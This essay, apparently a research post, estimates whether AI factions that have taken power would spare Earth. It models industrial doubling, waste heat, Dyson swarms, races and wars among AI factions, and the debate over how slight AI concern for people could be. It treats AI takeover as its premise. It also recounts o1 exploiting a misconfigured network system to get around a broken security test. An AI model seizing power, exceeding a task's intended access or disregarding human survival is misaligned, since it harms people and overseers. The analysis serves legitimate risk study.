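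Given Ord's estimate of the number of stars, a month's delay still loses between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion of them. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters. His argument concerns a civilisation that uses the extra time to improve its chances, or to do better in every galaxy it reaches, so the benefits of delay also grow with the total number of stars. Sparing one planet has no such benefit, so his argument would not sway an AI that counted the stars it would give up.

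An AI with no rival would also have reasons of its own to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by even one part in 5 billion. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes could reach about 760 million galaxies if launched at 80% of the speed of light, and 4.1 billion if launched at 99%. An AI that could raise its probes' speed from 80% to 99% by doing research for a few thousand years should do so. If research rather than industry determined when the probes left, slower industrial growth on Earth might not delay them at all.

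These results depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that speeds up the expansion of space keeps the same density forever. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach, and waiting a month would lose even less. If dark energy grew denser, the expansion would eventually tear galaxies and atoms apart. Measurements put the quantity that determines whether its density changes within about 10% of the standard value, so this would be roughly 100 billion years away or more, and a month would still be a tiny part of the time available.

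An AI's impatience matters much more than the galaxies it loses by waiting. Suppose an AI values anything it gets next year 1% less than the same thing this year. Waiting a month would reduce the value of its plans by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the share of galaxies it would lose in that month. It would also put almost no value on galaxies that its probes would take millions of years to reach, so it would care mainly about the Solar System, and Earth is a larger share of the Solar System than of the reachable universe.

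Greenblatt accepts that an AI with only a tiny motive to save people might not do so if a month's delay mattered to it much more than one part in a million. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.001% a year, so only an extremely patient AI would stay below it. He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover, especially a slow one, and more reason to accept deals from humans. This makes impatience less likely in an AI that has already taken over, but doesn't rule it out.

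### Two factions, one of which waits

Suppose two factions start with equal amounts of industry and the same doubling time, T. One starts growing immediately and the other waits for a time D. After a time t, the first has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the second by 2^((t−D)/T). The first is then 2^(D/T) times as large as the second, so the share held by the faction that waited is

1 / (1 + 2^(D/T))

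The elapsed time t cancels out. As long as both factions keep doubling at the same rate, the one that waited stays behind by the same ratio. The table shows its share of their combined industry for different delays.

| Doubling time | One day's delay | 30 days' delay | One year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 50.0% | 49.5% | 44% |
| One year | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33% |
| 30 days | 49.4% | 33% | 0.02% |
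| 7 days | 47.5% | 5% | practically nothing |

With a doubling time of 30 days, a month's delay reduces a faction's share from a half to a third. That loss, a sixth of the total, is about ten billion times the share that an AI with no rival would lose by waiting as long.

A faction that started out larger could wait longer without falling behind. If it had twice as much industry as its rival, it could wait for one doubling time and end up level. Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more factions. Among ten equal factions with a doubling time of 30 days, one that waited 30 days while the others grew would end up with 5% of the total industry instead of 10%. If it grew while the other nine waited, it would end up with 18%.

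The most alarming entries in the table may combine Christiano's guess of about a month's delay with growth rates it wasn't meant to cover. He said the delay would depend heavily on how AI development unfolded, and that it would be hours or days on the view held by Soares and Yudkowsky, which he finds implausible. If sparing Earth always delayed the considerate faction by a twelfth of a doubling time, that faction would end up with 48.6% however fast industry grew.

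Faster industry would shorten some delays but not others. If a faction had to build its mines and factories on worse sites, or add better cooling, faster robots would finish the extra work sooner. Moving machines to another planet might still take months, because travel time depends on orbits and rocket speeds. A faction whose industry doubled every week could lose a great deal of growth during the journey, unless it kept growing on Earth in the meantime. Estimating the loss therefore requires knowing both how quickly industry would double and how much of the delay robots could shorten.

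### Growing more slowly

A faction that spared Earth might start at the same time as its rival but grow at a slightly lower rate. The gap would then widen with every doubling. If the faction grows at a rate a fraction s lower while its rival doubles n times, its share is

1 / (1 + 2^(sn))

Getting from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output takes about 44 doublings. A faction that grew 1% more slowly than its rival throughout would end 0.44 of a doubling behind and hold 42% of the total. One that grew 10% more slowly would end 4.4 doublings behind and hold 4.5%.

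These results don't depend on the doubling time. Growing 1% more slowly has the same effect on the final shares whether the 44 doublings take a year or a century. This slowdown has the same effect as a single delay of about five months if industry doubles every year, or about three days if it doubles every week.

But Earth should hold a faction back only while much of its industry is there, which can't be for more than about the first 13 doublings if the planet is to stay habitable. If the slower growth ended at that point, the considerate faction would do much better:

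| How much more slowly it grows | Slower for 13 doublings | Slower for all 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 42% |
| 5% | 39% | 18% |
| 10% | 29% | 4.5% |

Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm would not slow growth in this way. A faction that gave up 0.7% of its sunlight to keep a ring clear around the Sun would end up with that much less energy, but could grow at the normal rate until then. Restraint is damaging when it takes the same percentage off the growth rate at every stage, and it is hard to see why sparing Earth would require that once most industry was in space.

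Faster growth could widen the gap again. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, so an early lead keeps increasing. In one of the learning curves discussed earlier, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. When the doubling time is a year, a faction that loses a month has 48.6% of the total. After 14 doublings, the doubling time would be about 23 days, and the same lost month would leave that faction with about 29%.

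Forethought concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard. This assumes that other countries don't learn from the leader fast enough to catch up, which they might do by buying its products or copying its machines. If the leader refused to trade in order to prevent this, it would have to make everything itself, which would slow it down.

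A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would rarely leak once no human knew them. On this view, even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That seems a lot to assume when AI factions are competing for control of the Solar System. Accelerating growth could turn a month's lead into near-total dominance, but the faction that fell behind would see this coming and have strong reason to attack.

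### When a lead lasts

The formulas describe factions that are still growing. Once they run out of room, the effect of a delay depends on what each faction is entitled to. If each had a secure claim to half the Sun's light, the faction that waited would fill its share one month late, and after that the two would be equal. The faction that waited would have lost one month of sunlight out of about five billion years.

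If the Sun were an open-access resource, whose light anyone could take and nobody could reserve, the factions would keep building collectors until they ran out of space. The shares in the tables would then become permanent, unless somebody changed them by force. The same one-month delay could therefore reduce a faction's share from a half to a third forever, or make no lasting difference, depending on whether rivals could agree on a division and enforce it.

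Distant galaxies might also go to whoever got there first. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a Dyson swarm would take between 24 minutes and six hours to collect enough energy to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. The time depends on the type of rocket used for braking, and the estimate assumes that the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. A faction whose swarm was ready a month before its rival's could have probes on the way to all of these galaxies before the rival launched any.

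But the 30-gram replicator doesn't exist. Armstrong and Sandberg chose its weight partly by comparison with acorns, which build large structures from a very small start. Their reasonable upper limit for the weight is 500 tonnes, based on a design from 1980. With replicators that heavy, the launches would use 754 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, and a month's lead would be enough for less than one part in 9,000 of them.

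Launching first also doesn't guarantee arriving first. If a galaxy is a billion light years away and the probes travel at nearly the speed of light, a probe that leaves a month late can overtake by going about one part in 12 billion faster. On the way to the nearest star, it would have to go about 2% faster. A short lead therefore secures nearby stars much better than distant galaxies. It would secure the galaxies too only if both factions had already reached the highest practical speed, or if the leader stopped its rival from launching.

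Even a probe that arrived first might not keep what it found. It would have to build up an industry before the rival's probe arrived a month later, so the value of its lead would again depend on the doubling time. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that robots could dismantle Mercury in 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. This is about 55 doublings of the collecting area, or one every seven months on average. At that pace, a probe that arrived a month late would still get about 47.5% of the system if growth alone determined each side's share. With a doubling time of a week, the first to arrive would get nearly everything.

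A war could make a small lead permanent much sooner. In a simple model of combat, each side destroys the other's weapons at a rate proportional to the number of weapons it has left itself. If both sides' weapons are equally good, a side's fighting strength is proportional to the square of the number it has. A faction with 6% more weapons than its rival could destroy all of the rival's and keep a third of its own. With twice as many, it would keep 87%.

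By this reckoning, a month's delay with a one-year doubling time could be fatal, even though it produces a gap of only 6%. But the model leaves out defences, surprise and weapons that survive a first attack. If the losing side could still destroy most of the winner's industry, as nuclear powers can do to each other today, a 6% advantage would probably not make an attack worthwhile. Whether a faction could safely wait would depend on how well it could defend itself while slightly weaker, and no one knows whether attack or defence would be easier for superintelligences.

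### The exception for races

These calculations are relevant to the exception that Christiano and Greenblatt both make for races. Christiano's exception covers AIs at war, which may need to grow fast or take people's resources to win.

Greenblatt's exception is narrower, because it also requires that keeping people alive take a substantial fraction of an AI's resources. A month's delay would meet that condition if industry doubled every 30 days or faster. It would hardly meet it if industry doubled every year, because the faction would end up with 48.6% instead of 50%. Christiano's exception could still apply, because a difference that Greenblatt wouldn't call substantial might decide a war.

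A race could make Earth uninhabitable before it wiped out humanity, because keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable.

Greenblatt also notes that if only some of the AIs wanted rapid industrial expansion, it would happen anyway unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them. A faction that held back for Earth's sake could therefore fall behind its rivals and still see them make the planet uninhabitable. Its restraint would help only if it controlled Earth or persuaded the others to hold back too. This is a more serious problem for the case that AIs would spare Earth than the length of the delay. An AI with a weak wish to spare Earth might accept a 1% loss to save the planet, but it has no reason to accept any loss if its rivals will ruin the planet anyway.

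Soares replied to Christiano that one AI might gain a decisive advantage too quickly for a long fight over resources. If he is right, one AI would soon have no rivals and could spare Earth by giving up one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Its choice would depend on whether it cared about people at all, which Soares doubts.

Industrial growth alone is unlikely to give one AI a quick victory. A month's head start would make its industry ten times as large as that of a rival growing at the same rate only if industry doubled every nine days or faster. An AI whose industry grew 10% faster than its rival's would need about 33 doublings to get that far ahead. An industry confined to Earth would have made the planet uninhabitable long before then. To win early, an AI would probably need a large lead in research, a successful attack, or control of the rival's computers.

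If the contest ended within one or two doublings of industry, industry would be only two to four times as large as it is today, and its waste heat would still be far from making Earth uninhabitable. Weapons could make Earth uninhabitable much sooner. An AI that expected such a short contest would also have the least reason to hold back, because it would have no later chance to make up for losing.

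## Whether AI factions would use up Earth before moving into space

People who expect AIs to leave Earth early, such as Schmidhuber, point out that machines are well suited to space. Robots don't need air or food, sunlight is constant away from a planet, and asteroids contain plenty of metal that nobody owns.

People who expect AIs to start with Earth reply that industry gets its materials wherever they are easiest to extract. Humans have long known that asteroids are rich in metal, but they still mine their iron ore on Earth. A superintelligence would find spaceflight far easier than people do, but it would also find strip mining easier, so its abilities alone don't show which it would choose.

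In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares addresses the suggestion that an AI might mine asteroids instead of using Earth's resources. He answers that it could use both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's. A growing industry can expand on Earth and in space at the same time, so people's survival depends on how large the part on Earth becomes before expansion in space takes over.

### How much heat Earth can shed

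Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and radiates the same amount back into space. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Heat from nuclear power or fossil fuels adds to the heat from absorbed sunlight, so the surface warms until Earth radiates both.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming with a simple energy balance. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and Earth's averages about 288 K (15°C). If x is industrial heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the warming is

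ΔT = 288 K × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

Starting from roughly today's energy use, this gives:

| Doublings | Energy use (trillion watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8 K |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 3 K |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 K |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 40 K |
| 13 | 163,840 | 135% | 68 K |

After six doublings, industry would add 2.5 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam give for human greenhouse gases today. The real warming would probably be two or three times what their formula gives, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Balbi and Lingam don't claim that the formula is precise. For industrial regions in 2100, it gives 0.36 to 1.8 K of warming, while a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

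Even without feedbacks, 11 K of warming would probably make much of the tropics deadly outdoors and ruin farming in most of the world. Davidson and Hadshar expect about one doubling a year from automated factories, and at that rate industry would produce enough heat for this in ten years. With Binder's slower start, the first two doublings of energy production would take 6.6 years, and the total would be about 16 years if each later doubling took 1.2 years. The oceans would not delay the warming for long, since that much heat would warm their top hundred metres by several degrees a year.

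In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists boiling the oceans among the ways that industry could kill people. Boiling them dry would take more than 600 years even if industry gave off as much heat as Earth receives from the Sun, but people would die long before the oceans were gone.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat brings the surface to 100°C, and treats it as a hard limit that greater efficiency can't avoid. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, energy use would have to double between 13 and 14 times to reach it. An industry that halved the energy it needed per machine could still double its output once more without adding heat. But the surface would become too hot for people long before it reached 100°C.

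The main reason to expect AIs to stay on Earth after it becomes too hot for people is that machines can tolerate more heat. Chips already run at temperatures that would kill a person. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving AI data centres into space, where radiators could get rid of their heat without warming Earth. A faction that didn't care about people would have little reason to do this until about the twelfth or thirteenth doubling. If it stayed on Earth from the tenth doubling to the thirteenth, its industry would grow eightfold.

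### Ways to put off the heat

Solar power on the ground would add less heat, because most of the light that panels absorb would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam count as extra heat only the absorbed light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. But panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover nearly a quarter of all land to supply 1,280 trillion watts. After ten doublings, even covering the planet's entire surface, oceans included, would not be enough, so people would lose their sunlight even if no one had built a Dyson swarm.

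A faction that wanted to keep people alive could cool Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. To cancel the heat of ten doublings, it would have to reflect about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs. Each further doubling would require reflecting twice as much, so this method might offset a few more doublings but not many.

Levin expects people to fight back against industrial growth that would kill them, unless AIs disempowered everyone almost instantly. If AIs already hold power, as assumed here, people probably couldn't stop the growth, and fighting over it might kill them sooner than the heat would.

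These numbers support Christiano's view, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that industrial by-products matter more than a Dyson swarm. After ten doublings, AIs would be using about one part in 19 billion of the Sun's output, and Earth would already be close to uninhabitable.

Soares also mentions burning the biosphere for fuel, and says from memory that a square metre of it contains about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight. That is about right for an average square metre of land. All living things together contain enough energy to run today's economy for about 30 years, but an industry ten doublings larger would use it up in under two weeks. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. It could be larger than that for factions whose industry is still in its first few doublings, although forests are slower to harvest than coal seams.

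### What it takes to leave

Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 megajoules, and sending it out of Earth's gravity takes 63. Rockets waste most of their fuel's energy, so they actually use around 500 megajoules per kilogram. Even so, the energy humanity uses today could launch about 40 tonnes every second. In orbit, a solar panel weighing 10 kg per square metre would take about seven months to generate the energy used to launch it, and one weighing 1 kg per square metre would take three weeks.

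The steel in heavy machinery takes about 20 megajoules per kilogram to make and some 25 times as much to launch. A faction that shipped whole steelworks into space would therefore grow slowly. It would do better to send chips and precision parts, and make everything heavy from local rock. The Moon is a good place for this because leaving it takes less than 3 megajoules per kilogram, and without air resistance an electric catapult could launch the cargo.

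Engineers call the first set of equipment a seed factory, because it would build the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg cite two designs from 1980: a NASA plan for a lunar factory that could copy itself, and Robert Freitas's fusion-powered space probe, which is the source of their 500-tonne upper limit for a replicator. The probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. Both designs assumed the technology that people expected in 1980, so they are weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence's factory could copy itself.

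At today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching a 500-tonne seed into low orbit would cost $750 million. A million-tonne seed would cost $1.5 trillion, or $100 billion if the price fell to $100 per kilogram. A faction in control of the world economy could afford either. Designing the seed looks much harder than launching it, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself even on Earth, where its owner could buy whatever it couldn't make. A seed that relied on chips from Earth would be easier to build, but its owner would have to keep and defend the chip factories on the ground.

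### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power a mine and an electric catapult that throws material off the planet. Factories in space turn the material into solar collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining and launches.

The estimate assumes that a third of the sunlight collected reaches Mercury as usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into launching material, and that half the planet's material is usable for collectors. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and turning it into a working collector takes five years.

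The plan is fast because the collectors are thin, with about 4 kg of material per square metre. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels would power the launch of enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. Power would grow in five-year steps at first and then more smoothly. Most of the planet's mass would be launched in the last four years.

Mercury might melt before it is completely taken apart. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, much of the Sun's output would be going into one small planet towards the end of the process. If all of that energy turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. Keeping the launch equipment solid would add decades to the schedule, or thousands of years if the equipment had to stay at 1,000 K. I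 think this rules out the 31-year figure, at least for taking apart the whole planet.

This doesn't rule out a swarm, because builders could use less material. Armstrong and Sandberg mention film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Iron film that thin would need about a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt, not counting the struts. Asteroids are also spread out, so they shed heat more easily than a planet. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* who had rebuilt the Mercury model thought the planet was unlikely to be disassembled, and had tried asteroids and swarms closer to the Sun. The commenter hasn't published the results, partly for fear of showing that swarms are easier to build than people think, so nobody else can check them.

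### When the sunlight would fade

The swarm's collecting area doubles about every seven months on the 31-year schedule, so it would block only about 3% of the Sun's light after 28 years. Until then, somebody on Earth would notice little change. The share blocked would rise to 9% two years before the swarm was complete and 30% one year before.

Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, though infrared from the swarm might keep Earth warm without letting plants grow.

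If factories on Earth doubled every year while the swarm was being built, their waste heat would threaten people about 18 years before the swarm dimmed the Sun noticeably. Building the swarm faster could close that gap. If each collector took six months to make instead of five years, and heat on Mercury didn't limit construction, the swarm would be finished in five or six years under otherwise the same assumptions. But robots that could build collectors ten times faster could presumably build factories on Earth faster too.

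### Taking matter out of the Sun

A swarm collects the Sun's light but leaves its mass intact. Taylor expects AIs to use the mass too, because the speed of the best possible computer depends on the energy contained in its own mass. She adds that useful technologies rarely disappear once invented. A united regime might hesitate to do something so hard to reverse, but rivals would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines before anyone else did.

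One proposal is to scoop hot gas off the Sun with very strong magnetic fields. A commenter on Taylor's essay objected that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in 20 million years, which makes her estimate of 10,000 years look far too short.

Lifting a kilogram off the Sun's surface takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules. If AIs spent the Sun's entire energy output on this for 10,000 years, they would remove about a hundred times Earth's mass, or 0.03% of the Sun. They could go faster by fusing some of the hydrogen they removed, since each kilogram fused would release enough energy to lift about 3,000 more.

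Fusion could supply the energy but would not get rid of the heat. To remove half of the Sun in 10,000 years, AIs would have to use around a thousand times its present output. If 1% of that energy escaped evenly in all directions, Earth would receive ten times as much energy as it does now. Earth would also drift out to about twice its present distance as the Sun's gravity weakened.

Removing less gas from the Sun would do Earth much less harm. A thousandth of the Sun's mass is 333 Earths, about three quarters of the mass of all the planets together. But any industry able to lift that much gas would already be far too big to fit on Earth, so Earth's fate would not depend on whether the gas was removed.

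### What factions would fight over first

The factions would therefore first compete for power stations, chip factories, mines, ports and launch sites on Earth. These already have working supply chains, so whoever took them over could start growing at once.

The next resource to matter would be Earth's capacity to shed heat. Any faction could use it, so one that used less energy for people's sake would leave more room for its rivals' heat. Binder argues in his interview with Forethought that competition makes restraint on growth unstable, and a shared limit on heat would be a clear case of this. Metal-rich asteroids and sunny sites near Mercury would matter later, and the Sun's mass last. This order also fits the economist Robin Hanson's result that colonists leave home late.

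A faction that skipped Earth from the start would fall far behind. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels would deliver about 3 billion watts, less than 1/6,000 of the power humanity uses now. A space industry that began with that would need nearly 13 doublings to match the industry on Earth that its rival had seized on the first day. Even if the space industry doubled every seven months, while industry on Earth doubled every year and stopped growing after 13 doublings, it would take about 15 years to overtake. Earth would have become too hot for people after ten years.

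Leaving after a few doublings is more realistic. Suppose two equal factions each go through six doublings on Earth. One then puts all its new industry in space, while the other keeps building on Earth for longer before it follows. The first faction's share of their combined industry would depend on how much more slowly things grow in space:

| How much longer a doubling takes in space | Rival leaves after 10 doublings | Rival leaves after 13 doublings |
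|---|---|---|
| No longer | 50% | 50% |
| 10% longer | 44% | 39% |
| 25% longer | 36% | 27% |
| Twice as long | 20% | 8% |

The table leaves out the time spent on the journey and any fighting.

If industry doubled faster in space than on Earth, the faction that left first would come out ahead, whether or not it cared about people. Constant sunlight could make doublings faster there, but the energy needed to launch heavy equipment and the difficulty of replacing hundreds of Earth's industries could slow them. Nobody has yet run a mine or a steelworks off Earth, so there are no data on whether the sunlight or these obstacles would matter more by the sixth doubling.

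## Whether an AI would pay even a negligible cost

Suppose one AI has no rivals left. By the earlier estimates, leaving Earth habitable might delay it by a month and make it lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. People still disagree about whether it would accept even that.

### The billionaire's $77

The billionaire in Yudkowsky's comparison is Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH. Yudkowsky claims only that being rich doesn't make Arnault want to spend $77 on any particular thing, not that Arnault has never done any good. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random $77 gifts, he could make only 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible gifts than that, so any particular one would be unlikely.

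Readers objected that the real Arnault does give to charity. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, or 0.06% of his $170 billion. That percentage is more than a million times the share of a Dyson swarm's sunlight that an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. So the very rich can have small generous motives. But Arnault chooses which causes to support, and an AI might not choose humanity.

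Another objection is that people already have Earth and its sunlight, so they would not be asking for a gift. One reader suggested a different comparison: a billionaire seizes your company, which earned $77 a year, and you ask him to keep paying you that much so you don't starve. Most people would find this harder to refuse, but only because they have some sense of fairness or pity. An AI with neither would treat leaving people their sunlight as the same loss as giving it to them.

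### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect the weaker side

People might hope to trade for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

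This compares trade with no trade. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land and uses it itself. An AI with that option would do better by trading with people only if

G > V − C

where G is what it gains from the trade, V is what it could make with people's land and sunlight, and C is what it would use up in taking them. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their hay. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but they often got richer by taking it.

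Some of Yudkowsky's critics reply that C is usually large. Many countries with weak armies survive because their neighbours would lose more from a war than from a compromise. This argument is reasonable for AIs that are still subject to human laws and depend on human suppliers. It is much weaker once AIs hold effectively all power, because people could then do little to raise the cost of a seizure.

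### Why some AI might want all the sunlight

An AI content with a few gigawatts would not need to take Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky doesn't expect every AI to be like this, because companies have no reason to stop at one that is. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can solve very hard problems, and he thinks training an AI on such problems makes it more persistent.

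Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a secret file, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the file. He also points to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about pawns but fights for every one because its search for winning moves leads it to.

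These examples show persistence in reaching a goal, which is different from pursuing more after reaching it. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the test suggests that o1 sought anything further once it had the file. A reader mentioned HexHex, a program that learned the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. Once it is sure to win, it often takes longer than it needs to finish, and its developers found this hard to change.

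Yudkowsky's technical arguments bear more directly on whether an AI would ever have enough. A lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because handing off all the work would take the least effort. And if training produces an AI with a hundred different wants, he thinks at least one of them will probably be a want that more energy can always satisfy slightly better. That one want would be enough to make the AI enclose the whole Sun. This is plausible, but nobody can yet check what a superintelligence would want.

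Yudkowsky claims to have refuted only the argument that the Solar System's size would protect people from AIs that don't care about them, and he is right. He also believes that nobody can make an AI care about people with current methods, but he calls that a different, longer argument and doesn't make it here.

### How little concern would be enough

Christiano argues that humans routinely spend larger shares of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend much more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods that hardly anyone believes in. A billionth, the upper end of his range for what an AI might gain by killing everyone, would be about $100,000 a year.

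Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, agreed with nearly all of this. He also answered Soares's argument that killing people would be easier than watching them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman thinks an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human with little energy compared to what human bodies use, and therefore with far less than a trillionth of its resources.

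The argument still needs a reason to expect that AIs would care about humans at all. Christiano starts from humans, the one intelligent species we know. They care a little about weaker creatures, and he thinks they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what those creatures want. No one designed humans to be kind, whereas AIs learn from human writing and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. Such a small amount of kindness would hardly ever be a disadvantage in training, so there would be little pressure to remove it.

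Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans became kind through a series of accidents that AI training won't repeat. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares points out that humans can often tell who only pretends to care about them, so pretenders do worse. Yudkowsky lists about ten such causes, including the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thinks such a long list weakens their argument, because if ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds would probably have some causes of kindness of their own. But he concedes that an AI would lose its kindness if kindness were a serious handicap during training and the training went on long enough.

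Christiano's case seems good enough that no one can be nearly certain an AI wouldn't care about people, but one species is a very small sample. He and Yudkowsky have similar pictures of an AI with many messy wants. Yudkowsky expects at least one of those wants to be unlimited, while Christiano thinks one may well be kind. Both could be right about the same AI, which would then have to weigh its desire for sunlight against its slight concern for people.

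### A share of wealth, or one project among many

The discussion of Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research was mainly about how an AI would weigh the resources needed to spare Earth. Suppose the AI has resources R and sparing Earth takes a fraction f of them.

- If the AI sets aside a fixed share s of whatever it has for people, it spares Earth when s > f. Its total wealth makes no difference.
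- If the AI asks of each project what else it could do with the same resources, it spares Earth only when Earth is worth more to it than fR. The richer it is, the more Earth has to be worth.

By the earlier estimate, a month's delay would lose the AI at least 17 billion stars. An AI that set aside a billionth of its wealth for people would easily accept this loss, but one that weighed sparing Earth against its other projects would accept it only if it valued a living Earth more than anything it could do with those stars.

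One commenter compared the second kind of caring to valuing a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Someone with those values would buy only peaches, unless they also wanted variety, rather than spend 1% of their money on apples. The commenter concluded that slight concern for people would achieve nothing by default, and that Greenblatt had assumed some extra mechanism to make it matter.

Greenblatt replied that he would call that a slight preference. He counts someone as caring slightly about something if they would use about a billionth or a trillionth of their resources on it, even after learning that they are extremely rich. He denied that this relies on a taste for variety. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That seems true, but their refusal may come more from a rule against killing than from how they divide their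 resources, and they would keep that rule even if it lost them far more than a billionth of what they have.

His critics think he is treating a human weakness as a feature of minds in general. People often give about the same amount to a cause whether it would help a thousand birds or a million. One critic argued that an advanced AI is unlikely to inherit this insensitivity to scale, because it would damage many of the AI's other abilities. Another estimated how much computation an AI would forgo. If physics allows about 10³⁵ operations a second for each kilogram of matter, and a person needs a hundred times their own weight in matter to live comfortably, then the matter supporting one person could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations each second. The critic equated one second of this with three billion years of work by all existing computers.

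Whether an AI gives people a share may depend on how its wants combine. Suppose it tries to maximise

(1 − s) ln x + s ln y

where x is what it devotes to its other goals and y is what it devotes to people. It will then always give people exactly the share s, however rich it becomes. If it maximises x + wy instead, and w is less than 1, it will give them nothing. An AI whose wants bargained with one another like parties in a parliament might behave like the first formula. One that added everything up into a single score would be more like the second. Nobody knows which of these AI training tends to produce, and this matters at least as much as whether an AI cares.

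Even if an AI gave each of its wants a fixed share of its resources, humanity's share could be too small. The shares can't add up to more than the whole, so at most a billion wants could each get a billionth. If an AI had a trillion equally strong wants and only one was to be kind to people, people would get a trillionth. That would allow about two days' delay, which might be enough to scan people's brains but probably not to keep Earth habitable.

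Greenblatt also admits that an AI might care enough and still never act on it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. An AI in the middle of an enormous industrial expansion might do better, since this would only require adding one more constraint to its plans. He considers such a failure plausible but unlikely.

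### What slight concern might be for

An AI could care slightly about people without wanting them to live freely on Earth. Commenters on Greenblatt's notes suggested that it might remake the planet to maximise economic growth, beauty or obedience to the law, or settle for a crude imitation of people, as a child might accept a plush toy instead of a pet. Another commenter, writing about Christiano's argument, asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty, which would matter too if motives that small decide what happens to Earth.

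Soares thinks that even well-meant help would probably go wrong. For example, he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into beings that understood friendship. A human who met a young alien civilisation might likewise want to improve it, and the aliens might regard the result as a disaster. An AI could also ruin people by granting wishes that gave them power before they knew how to use it.

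Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the other side hates what you are doing and trying something else. If humans wanted to help a weaker species that could talk, most would ask before changing it, and a helper that was unsure could leave it alone. This made Soares a little more open to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people and change them in ways it preferred, instead of killing them, though that would still be a bad outcome for anyone hoping to be left in peace.

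An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth, so concern for other animals might help the planet more than concern for people would. One commenter pointed out that protecting whales and chimpanzees as well would take more resources, because their ecosystems are hard to separate. But an AI that wanted to protect them might find it simpler to keep the planet.

### Payment by others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt gives this slightly more weight than the AI's own concern for people. The reward could come from aliens the AI meets, from someone simulating it, or from distant agents it can never contact.

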